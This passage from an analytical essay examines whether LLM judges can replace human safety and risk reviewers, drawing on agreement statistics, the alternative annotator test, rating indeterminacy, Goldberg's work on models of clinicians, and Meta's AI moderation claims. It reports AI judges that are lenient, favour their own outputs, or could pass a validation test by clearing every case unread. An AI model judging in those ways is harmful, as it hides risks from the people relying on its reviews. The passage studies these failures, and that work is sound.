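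Part of the difference from the first study probably comes from the number of raters, since an average of five ratings still contains a lot of individual quirks. By the same rough calculation as before, a model that knew the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.86 with such an average, and one participant would have a correlation of about 0.5 with the average of five others. On privacy, GPT-5, Gemma 3 (0.60) and Qwen 3 (0.62) all beat 0.5. These three may have matched the average better than a typical participant would, a better result than Wu, Kaushik and colleagues' conclusion suggests. On helpfulness, all five models fell well short of 0.5. The estimate is crude because the alpha of 0.36 covers the privacy and helpfulness questions together.

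The replies were also more alike than the texts in the first study. Meisenbacher and colleagues had chosen most of those texts to vary in how easily they could be traced to their writers, and a tweet about lunch is easy to tell from a post about depression. GPT-5 had instructions to protect privacy, and participants found its replies helpful 87% of the time. When most replies are good, their order depends on small differences, so a model can get the order wrong even if its ratings are close to the participants' ratings.

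Four of the five models were open ones that Wu, Kaushik and colleagues could run on their own graphics card, and small open models had also done badly in the first study. Mistral's 0.07 is therefore weak evidence about the models a large company would use.

Still, some of the errors had nothing to do with the method and would have remained with more human raters. In one scenario, Emily asks for job-hunting tips, and the reply tells her about another friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed that this didn't answer her question, but all five models rated the reply as helpful in all five runs and explained that it directly addressed the task. In another scenario, Mistral found no financial data, although the scenario included credit card details.

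### Agreement on safety

Safety studies more often compare one AI judge with one person, as the second premise requires. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have a human life. Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether each reply broke a given rule. To check its verdicts, six people labelled 90 replies, two to each reply. Kappa was 0.71 between Claude and the people, and 0.76 between the people.

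This is about what the second premise asks for, but the gap grew when Huang and colleagues ran a larger check on 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The people had a kappa of 0.73 with each other and 0.65 with Claude. Two other judges did worse, and the results differed greatly from rule to rule:

| The chatbot must not | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | GPT-5.4 and people |
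|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim to have a human life | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| imitate human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| flatter the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| use hooks to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| All nine rules | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The figures for individual rules are rough because each is based on only 20 replies. But it makes sense that Claude did best on invented lives and poorly on flattery. If a chatbot mentions its childhood, a judge can see the invention in the text. To recognise flattery, a judge has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved, which is closer to weighing a risk. The human reviewers did this fairly consistently, and none of the three AI judges came close to matching them. On imitating human speech, by contrast, Claude agreed with the reviewers better than they agreed with each other, so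 the rules that are hard for people are not always hard for AI.

The check was also somewhat favourable to Claude. Huang and colleagues had rewritten the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their reading, and the annotators came from their research group. Another judge may apply the same rules differently. GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79% of the replies it checked for them, and Claude in 49%. Even so, the three judges ranked the tested chatbots in almost the same order. That may be enough for a benchmark, because a judge's strictness affects every chatbot and many individual errors average out over thousands of replies. But a company deciding whether to launch Run Together needs a correct verdict on that one feature.

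The base rate is a further reason for caution, because a kappa of 0.65 is unlikely in a real queue. The published agreement and kappa imply that roughly half of the labels in the larger check were violations, and Claude's verdicts differed from the people's about 18% of the time. If Claude missed 18% of dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 18% of safe ones in a queue where 1 case in 20 was dangerous, its kappa would be about 0.26. Agreement between people would probably fall too, so Claude might still compare well with them.

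Other safety studies report similar results. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), LLM judges and three people decided whether 80 samples of models' reasoning and answers were unsafe. The judges agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.62 on the reasoning and 0.74 against 0.68 on the answers. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual annotators on safety labels in South Asian languages. Kappa rose only to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as smaller disagreements.

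Agreement tends to be worse on matters of degree. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on whether a chatbot had refused a request, but only 0.20 on how well its reply drew on psychology, which they rated from 1 to 5. Basic kappa exaggerates that drop because it counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement. The LLM judge's ratings were on average 0.56 points higher than one annotator's and 0.94 points higher than the other's. If an AI reviewer were that generous about a product's safeguards, it could approve the product unconditionally when a human reviewer would have set conditions.

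On yes-or-no questions that a text plainly answers, a good LLM judge can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. None of these studies had professional reviewers decide whether a product could launch. The closest comparison is probably the earlier study of car hazards, in which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the engineers more often than it agreed.

### Consistency and accuracy

An AI reviewer is consistent if it gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same case, and accurate if its verdicts are right. Consistency is much easier to study because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answers.

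Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this with six LLM judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had GPT-4o mini answer 356 prompts. Of these, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions such as whom to hire, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm or crime. They also translated the prompts and answers from English into five other languages. The judges then answered yes or no on six criteria, including whether an answer was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave any warnings.

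On the English answers about violence and similar harms, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time on average, and alpha was 0.60. On regulated advice and decisions, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. One likely reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges marked most of them safe.

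Percent agreement can be high even when alpha is negative. Suppose, as an extreme case, that five judges clear every answer and a sixth blocks every answer. Ten of the 15 possible pairs of judges agree on each answer, so percent agreement is 67%. But alpha is −0.2, because the judges never agree that one answer is less safe than another. A company that looked only at percent agreement could wrongly believe its judges shared a standard.

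Alpha for safety on regulated advice was close to zero in all six languages, although the published figures for French and Farsi are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error. Agreement also varied by criterion. On violence, the judges agreed well about whether an answer was a refusal (alpha of 0.90 in English) but hardly at all about whether it was culturally sensitive (alpha of 0.03).

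Individual judges also contradicted themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked them too. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the answers, gave the same safety verdict on every piece of regulated advice in every language. That verdict was presumably "safe", since Haiku was the only judge that marked most of the answers unsafe. A system that marked every answer safe without reading it would be just as consistent, so GPT-4o mini's consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were correct.

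Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results don't show which judge was right. If two judges disagree about whether an answer is safe, at least one of them is wrong, unless the case has more than one defensible verdict. Judges can also agree and all be wrong, so the complete agreement among the 25 ratings that called the reply to Emily helpful doesn't prove that it was.

Asking the same model several times reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time. Using different models helps only if they make different errors. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a majority vote by three models on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while the best of the three models had 0.75 on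 its own. The vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97, depending on the criterion.

Consistency is still useful. A product team can't learn much from a reviewer who would approve Run Together on Monday and block it on Friday. If an AI reviewer always makes the same mistake, one new instruction may fix it once someone notices. Until then, every similar feature gets the same wrong verdict, whereas among ten human reviewers with different quirks, one might have objected.

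## Cases on which competent reviewers disagree

The third premise is that an AI is right if it matches the reviewers' verdict, which assumes that each case has one right verdict. Some cases don't, because two competent reviewers can read the same proposal under the same instructions and reach opposite conclusions, each with good reasons.

### Slips, strictness and indeterminate cases

Two reviewers might disagree about Run Together because one of them skimmed past the line saying that the feature shows when people usually run. Her verdict would be wrong, and she would change it as soon as her colleague pointed out the line.

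The two reviewers might also disagree because one is stricter throughout. Both notice the risk of stalking and think it equally likely, but she calls a feature high-risk at a much smaller chance of violence than he does. She would be stricter on other cases too, so on the same 200 proposals she might flag 24 and he might flag 10. The company can resolve this disagreement by deciding how much risk it accepts.

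Two reviewers can read everything, be equally strict, and still disagree because the instructions don't settle the case. For example, a company's rule might make a feature high-risk if it "reveals a person's location", and the feature might show that someone runs by the canal at six every morning. One reviewer counts that routine as a location, while the other doesn't because the app never shows where anyone is now. This is an indeterminate case, meaning that more than one rating is defensible under the instructions.

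A company can often tell whether reviewers disagree because of a slip, a difference in strictness, or an indeterminate case. A reviewer who made a slip probably won't repeat it if she gets the same file a few weeks later. Differences in strictness show up when several reviewers rate the same set of cases. If two equally strict reviewers still disagree after reading each other's reasons, the case is probably indeterminate.

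In a test of an AI reviewer, all three kinds look the same. The AI loses a point for contradicting the label, even when the label came from a slip or the AI's answer was just as defensible.

### How far professionals differ on the same file

*Noise*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a financial firm whose customer accidentally sent the same application to two offices. Staff in both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but their quotes differed so much that the customer went to a competitor.

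Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, also helped measure such differences at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters deciding what to pay on identical claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, which reports on the book Kahneman later co-wrote. He and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10%. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman also said that the underwriters differed by 55% and that people generally expect professionals to differ by about 10%.

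Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise* gives the example of one underwriter setting an annual premium of $9,500 and another setting $16,700. The $7,200 gap is 55% of the average of the two premiums. If the researchers measured differences this way, this was the median difference and half were larger, although the article seems to present it as one of the more extreme.

These figures don't translate directly to risk review. An underwriter can name any price, while a reviewer chooses among a few verdicts, so two reviewers with very different estimates of a risk may both approve the feature. The 55% also combines careless errors, differences in strictness and principled disagreement, and better training could remove only some of it. Still, underwriters can learn from past claims, which reviewers of new products mostly lack, so it would be surprising if reviewers were much more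 consistent than underwriters.

There is less evidence from safety work. Engineers checking finished ratings of car hazards agreed about 90% of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) collected ten sets of human ratings in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. In one set, four experts assessed the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. Pairs of experts agreed 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. These figures don't show how much of the disagreement was principled.

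### Forced choices and response sets

Researchers usually make each rater pick exactly one rating, which is called a forced choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with letting raters select every rating they find defensible, which it calls a response set. If the options are "low" and "high" risk, a reviewer's response set can contain only "low", only "high", or both. In a forced choice, a reviewer who finds both defensible has to pick one, and may do so out of habit or by guessing what the company wants.

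Suppose ten reviewers rate Run Together:

| | Accept "low" | Accept "high" | Pick when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers | yes | yes | "low" |
| Four reviewers | no | yes | "high" |
| All ten | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | "low", by 6 to 4 |

A tester who scores an AI against the majority label, "low", will mark "high" as wrong although all ten reviewers accept it, and will give "low" full marks although four reviewers think it misses a serious risk.

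The votes alone don't reveal the problem. If six reviewers accepted only "low" and four accepted only "high", they would vote the same way. Guerdan and colleagues describe the difference with a number, β, which in this example is the chance that a reviewer who picked "low" would also have accepted "high". It is 1 for the reviewers in the table and 0 for the truly divided group. The share of reviewers who accept "high" is then

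share who picked "high" + β × share who picked "low" = 0.4 + 0.6β

If the company labels a case high-risk when at least half of its reviewers would accept that rating, a β of 0.17 is enough to change the label from "low" to "high".

These distorted labels can lead a company to choose the worse of two AI reviewers. A test might have 80 clear cases, on which all reviewers accept the same single verdict, and 20 cases like the one in the table. The first AI gets 76 of the clear cases right and answers "high" on the other 20. The second gets 66 of the clear cases right and answers "low" on the other 20. The second AI wins by 86 to 76 when scored against the majority labels, but a typical reviewer would accept 96 of the first AI's verdicts and 78 of the second's.

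Guerdan and colleagues recommend getting response sets from the AI as well and measuring how far they are from the reviewers' sets. If every accepted verdict counted as correct, an AI could score well by favouring whichever rating reviewers seldom rule out. In the example, 0.6 of the reviewers accept "low" and 1.0 accept "high". An AI that accepts both is at a squared distance of (1 − 0.6)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.16. The distance is 0.36 for an AI that accepts only "high" and 1.16 for one that accepts only "low". The average over all cases is the mean squared error, and lower is better.

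Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as toxicity and factual consistency. They picked the best judge according to each of several measures of agreement, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block or estimated how common a problem was. Judges picked by the standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets.

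That is the largest loss they found, and on some tasks the standard method picked the best judge anyway. The experiment is good evidence that forced choices can mislead a company, but weaker evidence about how often they do. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second rating. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. If people accept second ratings less often than models do, the usual loss may be small.

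### The alternative annotator test

Unlike the studies of privacy ratings, the alternative annotator test that Calderon and colleagues designed holds the AI and each reviewer to the same standard. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one reviewer.
2. On each case, work out what share of the remaining reviewers the AI agrees with, and what share the left-out reviewer agrees with. Whoever has the higher share wins the case, and a tie counts as a win for both.
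3. Calculate the share of cases that the AI won, W(AI), and the share that the reviewer won, W(reviewer). The AI beats the reviewer if W(AI) is greater than W(reviewer) − ε by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using AI.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled people and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. They recommend at least three human raters and 50 to 100 cases.

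Suppose the AI and a left-out reviewer match the other reviewers equally well on 70 of 100 cases, the reviewer matches them better on 18, and the AI does on 12. Ties count for both, so W(AI) is 0.82 and W(reviewer) is 0.88. Although the reviewer did better, the AI wins with the allowance of 0.2 for experts, because it only has to score significantly above 0.68. With the allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, it would have to score significantly above 0.78, and it would not win.

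The rule is therefore most lenient when the AI replaces experts. This makes sense for a researcher who needs thousands of labels on a limited budget, but less sense for a company reviewing safety, which presumably pays for experts because mistakes can have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues do suggest requiring the AI to beat more than half of the reviewers when the stakes are high.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. In rating support for queer young people, GPT-4o and its smaller version each beat three of the four experts. But when the ratings were split into ten aspects, every model failed on four of them. The aspects that models struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. On images of skin lesions,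 every model tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape, such as asymmetry. A company that ran one test on overall verdicts could miss failures like these.

The same people have to rate all the cases, which is difficult in practice because a company usually spreads its cases among many reviewers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, removed this requirement. It draws at least three human ratings of each case, replaces one with the AI's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the test allows the AI to increase disagreement, or 1 − alpha, by up to 10%. For example, if human reviewers have an alpha of 0.4, the test allows it to fall as far as 0.34.

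Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 (35%) of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 (47%) with the best of five prompting methods for each combination. Some of that increase may be luck, since five attempts give a model more chances to pass. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of review is weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

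Neither test solves the problem of forced choices. Calderon and colleagues prove that when ratings are categories, the ideal AI by their measure always predicts the majority vote. In the example of the ten reviewers, an AI that answers "high" scores worse than the six who picked "low" and the same as the other four. An AI that answers "low" scores the same as the six and better than the four. The test therefore favours "low", which four reviewers reject, over "high", which all ten accept. A company would need to collect response sets to correct this.

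### Weak reviewers and rare cases

Calderon and colleagues point out that inconsistent human reviewers generally make the test harder for an AI to pass. If the remaining reviewers contradict each other, whether the AI or the left-out reviewer matches them better is largely luck, and the AI is unlikely to win by a significant margin. This counts against the objection that an AI can pass simply because the human reviewers are poor.

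Their results partly support this. In one dataset, crowd workers identified how two words were related, and pairs of them agreed only 33% of the time. Two models passed on the full dataset by beating exactly half of the workers. With only three workers and 100 cases, every model fell well short of passing on average. Being an adequate replacement for these workers is a low standard, and the two models that passed matched the majority label only 38% to 39% of the time.

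The objection is stronger when reviewers are weak in other ways. Suppose a company has two careful reviewers and two careless ones. An AI that beats only the careless ones has beaten half the panel, so it passes. Reviewers can also be consistent but wrong. If they all overlook the risk of stalking, for example, an AI that also overlooks it will pass easily.

The follow-up test also allows the AI more error when reviewers disagree more. At an alpha of 0.9, the AI may lower agreement by only 0.01, but at 0.3 it may lower it by 0.07. Omar and colleagues chose this rule because people naturally disagree more on subjective tasks. The rule would also make the test easier to pass for a company whose reviewers disagree because they are poorly trained, though the AI would still pass only if its result was unlikely to be luck.

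Rare cases are a more serious problem. If 1 change in 100 is seriously risky, a random sample of 100 changes has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The test would then measure only how the AI handles harmless changes.

Even when the sample includes a few high-risk cases, the test may pass an AI that misses all of them. Suppose 5 cases in 100 are high-risk and three careful reviewers each identify all 5. An AI that clears every case without reading it ties with each reviewer on 95 cases and loses on 5, so W(AI) is 0.95 and W(reviewer) is 1. The difference is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the AI counts as beating all three reviewers and passes. It would also pass with the allowance of 0.1.

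Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of their test for datasets in which one label is much more common than the others. This AI would also fail the follow-up test, which corrects for chance agreement. Replacing one reviewer's ratings with the AI's would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48, far more than the test allows. But the test still works only if the sample includes serious cases. Because it averages over all the cases, an AI could also pass while missing one especially dangerous kind of risk, if that kind is rare enough.

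### Handling an indeterminate case

When reviewers disagree because the instructions are vague, a company can rewrite the rule. For Run Together, the rule could say that showing when and where a named person usually exercises counts as revealing their location. An AI that answered "low" would then be wrong. Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying rating tasks fully wherever possible, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. But reviewers who follow a bad rule will agree on bad verdicts, so the company should decide what the rule ought to be before it looks at which version makes the AI score best.

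If the company can't settle a case by rule, it can record how many reviewers accept each rating instead of recording a single label. For Run Together, it would record that six of ten reviewers accept "low" and all ten accept "high". It doesn't need to do this for every test case. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, collecting both forced choices (one rating per reviewer) and response sets (every rating a reviewer accepts) for about 100 cases was enough to choose judges almost as well as collecting response sets for every case.

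Recording who holds which view also helps. An AI can pass the follow-up test while disagreeing with a minority of reviewers, and in a company that minority may be the three people who know most about child safety. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when the AI needs to reflect each group's views. This requires at least three ratings from each group on every case, which may be difficult for a small team of specialists.

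Recording a range of views doesn't decide whether a feature may launch. For live cases, an AI reviewer could list every verdict it finds defensible and escalate the case if the list contains both "approve" and "block". The number of escalated cases would depend heavily on the model. Guerdan and colleagues had models judge the fluency of summaries. When a model picked the negative rating, the probability that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model.

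When competent reviewers disagree on a case, it should go to someone with the authority to decide what the rule means. That person can then write down the decision so that reviewers and the AI treat similar features the same way. Escalating the case to whichever reviewer is free would not help much, because if ten competent reviewers would split six to four, the verdict would depend on who was working that day.

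## Whether the reviewers' verdict is the right standard

Even when a case has only one right verdict, the reviewers may not have reached it. To score an AI reviewer, a company has to choose a reference standard, the verdict that counts as correct. The third premise depends on where that verdict comes from.

### Four reference standards

Suppose a company wants to test an AI on Run Together and 200 other past proposals. The easiest standard to use is the verdict that one reviewer gave at the time, since this requires no extra work. But that standard includes her mistakes, and the AI can never score higher than she does, because her verdicts always match themselves. The company can therefore learn how well the AI imitates her, but not whether its judgement is better than hers.

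A majority vote corrects many occasional mistakes. If three reviewers each independently overlook a danger 10% of the time, at least two of them overlook it only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if none of the three ever thinks about stalking, a majority vote can't correct the omission.

Reviewers on an adjudicating panel compare their reasons before they settle on a verdict, so one person can change the result. A reviewer who remembers that schools use the running app can tell two colleagues who would otherwise have outvoted her. A panel can also examine dangers that only the AI raised, because people often recognise a danger once someone points it out. In the earlier test on privacy impact assessments, a panel could have sorted the models' unmatched risks into real ones and padding.

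Panels are expensive, and a senior member may sway the rest. A company might save money by sending a panel only the cases on which the AI and the original reviewer disagree, but the panel would then miss every mistake the two share.

The last option is to check what happened after launch, which can reveal harms that nobody predicted. But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was right. If a feature has a 5% chance of leading to an assault, approving it will look right 95% of the time.

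| Reference standard | What a company can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | How well the AI imitates her | Whether the AI is better than she is |
| A majority | Whether the AI avoids individual slips | Mistakes that most reviewers share |
| An adjudicating panel | Whether the AI's verdict survives a comparison of facts and reasons | Dangers that nobody on the panel recognises |
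| What later happened | Which approved proposals did visible harm | What blocked proposals would have done |

### One set of answers, two clinicians

In medicine, how safe an AI appears can depend on which expert rates it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) took 50 conversations about health, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and had four models reply. A reply was safe if it pointed out that information was missing, asked for it, or qualified its advice, and unsafe if it gave a confident answer anyway. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written them, and the four models also acted as judges.

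One clinician considered 52% of the replies appropriate and the other 70%. They agreed on 37 of the 50, with a kappa of 0.47. The LLM judges compared with them as follows:

| LLM judge | Replies judged appropriate | Difference from the stricter clinician | Difference from the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
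| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. A hospital that compared the judges only with the more lenient clinician would have had little reason to worry about Gemini or Grok.

The number of missed risks also depends on the clinician. The stricter one rejected 24 replies, and GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of those, so its sensitivity was 29%. The more lenient one rejected 15, and GPT-5.5 accepted 9 of those, so its sensitivity was 40%. GPT-5.5 did badly by either standard, but Gemini's rank depended on the clinician. Measured by kappa, Gemini was the second-best match for the stricter clinician and the worst for the more lenient one. With only 50 replies, that difference in rank could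 be due to chance.

A majority vote didn't settle the matter. Afrasyab, also a physician, cast the third vote and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority accepted 54% of them. If the third rater had always sided with the more lenient clinician, the majority would have accepted 70%.

Adding more AI judges didn't settle the question either. All four judges accepted 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected 8 of those 31 and the more lenient one rejected 5.

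The 50 replies answered only 33 different messages. The automatic deletion had cut 24 of these off mid-word, and seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where a doctor's caution hardly applies. But these oddities don't seem to explain the judges' leniency. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that really lacked information, the gap between the judges and the majority grew from 21 points to 29, although Afrasyab alone decided which replies belonged in that group.

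The study shows that a company could make the same AI look better or worse by choosing a different qualified expert. It can't show which clinician was right, because there were no patients whose recovery could have settled the question and some replies may have had more than one defensible rating.

### How a model can beat the people it learned from

Psychologists have good evidence that an AI trained on flawed verdicts need not be as flawed as the people who gave them. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reviewing studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well every time, even though the clinicians often had extra information. The psychologist Robyn Dawes revisited Meehl's book 25 years later in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. One example was predicting how professors would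 rate graduate students, where a weighted sum of test scores and grades did better than the intuition of supposedly skilled people. Later reviews found much the same for predictions of bankruptcies, heart attacks and parole violations.

Those formulas had an advantage that a company rarely has, because researchers could fit them to what actually happened. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could beat a person if it learned only from that person's verdicts. He used the work of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They had only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights that best reproduced the ratings:

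predicted rating = constant + w₁ × score 1 + w₂ × score 2 + … + w₁₁ × score 11

Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the patients' diagnoses. Of the 29 formulas, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When he built the formulas from one-seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 79% of the time.

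The gains were small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions 0.31. Goldberg explained the difference with an equation:

formula's advantage = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ measures how closely the formula predicts the psychologist's ratings, and averages 0.77. Rₑ measures how closely the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and is 0.46. G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions, and is 0.68. C is the correlation between the part of the ratings that the formula fails to explain and the part of the diagnoses that the best weighted sum fails to explain. It would be high if the psychologists were good at spotting informative combinations of scores, but it was only 0.08.

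The formula gains about 0.072 by applying the psychologist's usual approach every time (the first half of the equation) and loses about 0.046 by leaving out any skill that a weighted sum can't capture (the second half). It did better overall because the psychologists lost more through inconsistency than they gained from that skill.

Goldberg also quoted a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, experts on psychological testing, that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information means, a model of those judges will reproduce it.

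Suppose a reviewer sees 100 dangerous features. Twenty are dangerous because they could help stalkers, a risk she never recognises, and she misses 8 of the other 80 because she is tired. A model that learned her usual approach and always applied it would miss only the 20, compared with her 28. But if the company scored the model against her verdicts, it would lose points on the 8 features it judged correctly and she missed, and get full marks on the 20 it got wrong.

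Averaging several people's verdicts also removes slips. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula imitating a single psychologist, and modelling that average did not improve it. A simple formula developed from actual diagnoses reached 0.44. Much of the gap between the psychologists and the best possible prediction was therefore error they shared, which neither averaging nor imitation could remove.

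Goldberg's result doesn't apply straightforwardly to risk review. Someone had already reduced each patient to 11 numbers, so nobody had to notice a risk before weighing it. The diagnoses were also clinicians' judgements, so even this study had no standard independent of human opinion. A language model is far more flexible than a weighted sum. It can learn subtle combinations that Goldberg's formulas ignored, but it can also pick up a reviewer's quirks or add its own faults, such as the leniency in the medical study.

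### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram may be the largest current attempt to outperform human reviewers with models that learn from their past decisions. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that large language models had replaced about half of the company's requests for human moderation, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. According to Meta, in tests since March 2026 the models have made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations.

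The claim is plausible. Moderators judge many posts, so they presumably make many careless errors, and a model that learned their usual approach could avoid some of them. The gain is relative, meaning that if people made 100 mistakes on a set of posts, the models would make 87. Meta has not said how many mistakes people make.

Meta has not said who decided what a mistake was. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the figures come from internal tests and have not been independently verified. It adds that the published accounts don't explain what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, another summary of the Financial Times report, calls the tests preliminary.

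The best clue to who set the standard in the tests is in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which explains that the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deployment. If those reviewers also set the standard in the tests, the models come closer than ordinary moderators to the verdicts of Meta's best reviewers. That would be an improvement, but the tests would still count any misconception those reviewers share as correct.

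Meta's published accuracy figures depend on people's labels too. At the end of the first half of 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by Meta's own standard, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *precision metric*, a page on how the company measures this, acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes. Two people may label the same sample, and a third breaks any tie. This majority vote corrects one person's slip, but not an error that most of the labellers share. The figures also cover only removals, so they don't count harmful posts that Meta left up.

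Changes in how reviewers work can change their labels even if the content stays the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that involved adult nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half in a single quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and working methods for reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. A model trained on reviewers' earlier decisions might have learned the standard that Meta had just corrected.

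The company can also change the rules. SMEX, a digital rights group, thought the figures behind Meta's claim of better accuracy in early 2025 probably did not reflect what was happening on Meta's platforms, because the company had just changed how it assessed violations such as hate speech. If a company stops treating a certain insult as a violation, leaving it up no longer counts as a mistake, so the error rate can fall while users see just as many insults.

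Meta now plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are. This could hide errors if the models that measure violations make the same mistakes as the models that remove them. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. Some of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was more lenient in general. Afrasyab estimated that about 11 of the 16 points remained after allowing for this, but there were so few replies that even those could be due to chance.

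Some Meta staff describe its moderation much less favourably. One insider in the Financial Times report said that the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight. In November 2026 other employees told The Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly take down posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed their complaint that "skeleton teams" were left to deal with the results. Meta denied any political bias, repeated its test figures, and pointed out that users can appeal.

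The employees spoke anonymously, had seen colleagues lose their jobs, and gave no error rates, so their accounts don't refute the 13% figure. But both could be right, because the models could make fewer mistakes overall and still do much worse on some kinds of posts. For example, if moderators made 80 mistakes on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages, while the models made 55 and 32, the models would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 60% more outside English.

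Meta's results suggest that performance varies a lot between kinds of content. Its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If that test is comparable with the later ones, the models must do worse than the 13% average on some other kinds of content.

Outside evidence is limited. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, against 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that these are only the cases one organisation could document, and that they don't show that each removal was wrong or that AI was responsible. The count may have risen simply because more people had heard of the group.

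### Judging by what happened later

If a company could reliably see who its products hurt, it could avoid arguing about whose opinion to trust. For most product risks it can't, because harm often appears late and is hard to trace. Even if a woman learns that her stalker found her through Run Together, the cause may be a combination of the feature, a default setting and something she posted elsewhere. Causes are easier to trace in code review, where engineers can often link an outage to a specific change.

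Better records still wouldn't show what blocked features would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions being studied determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

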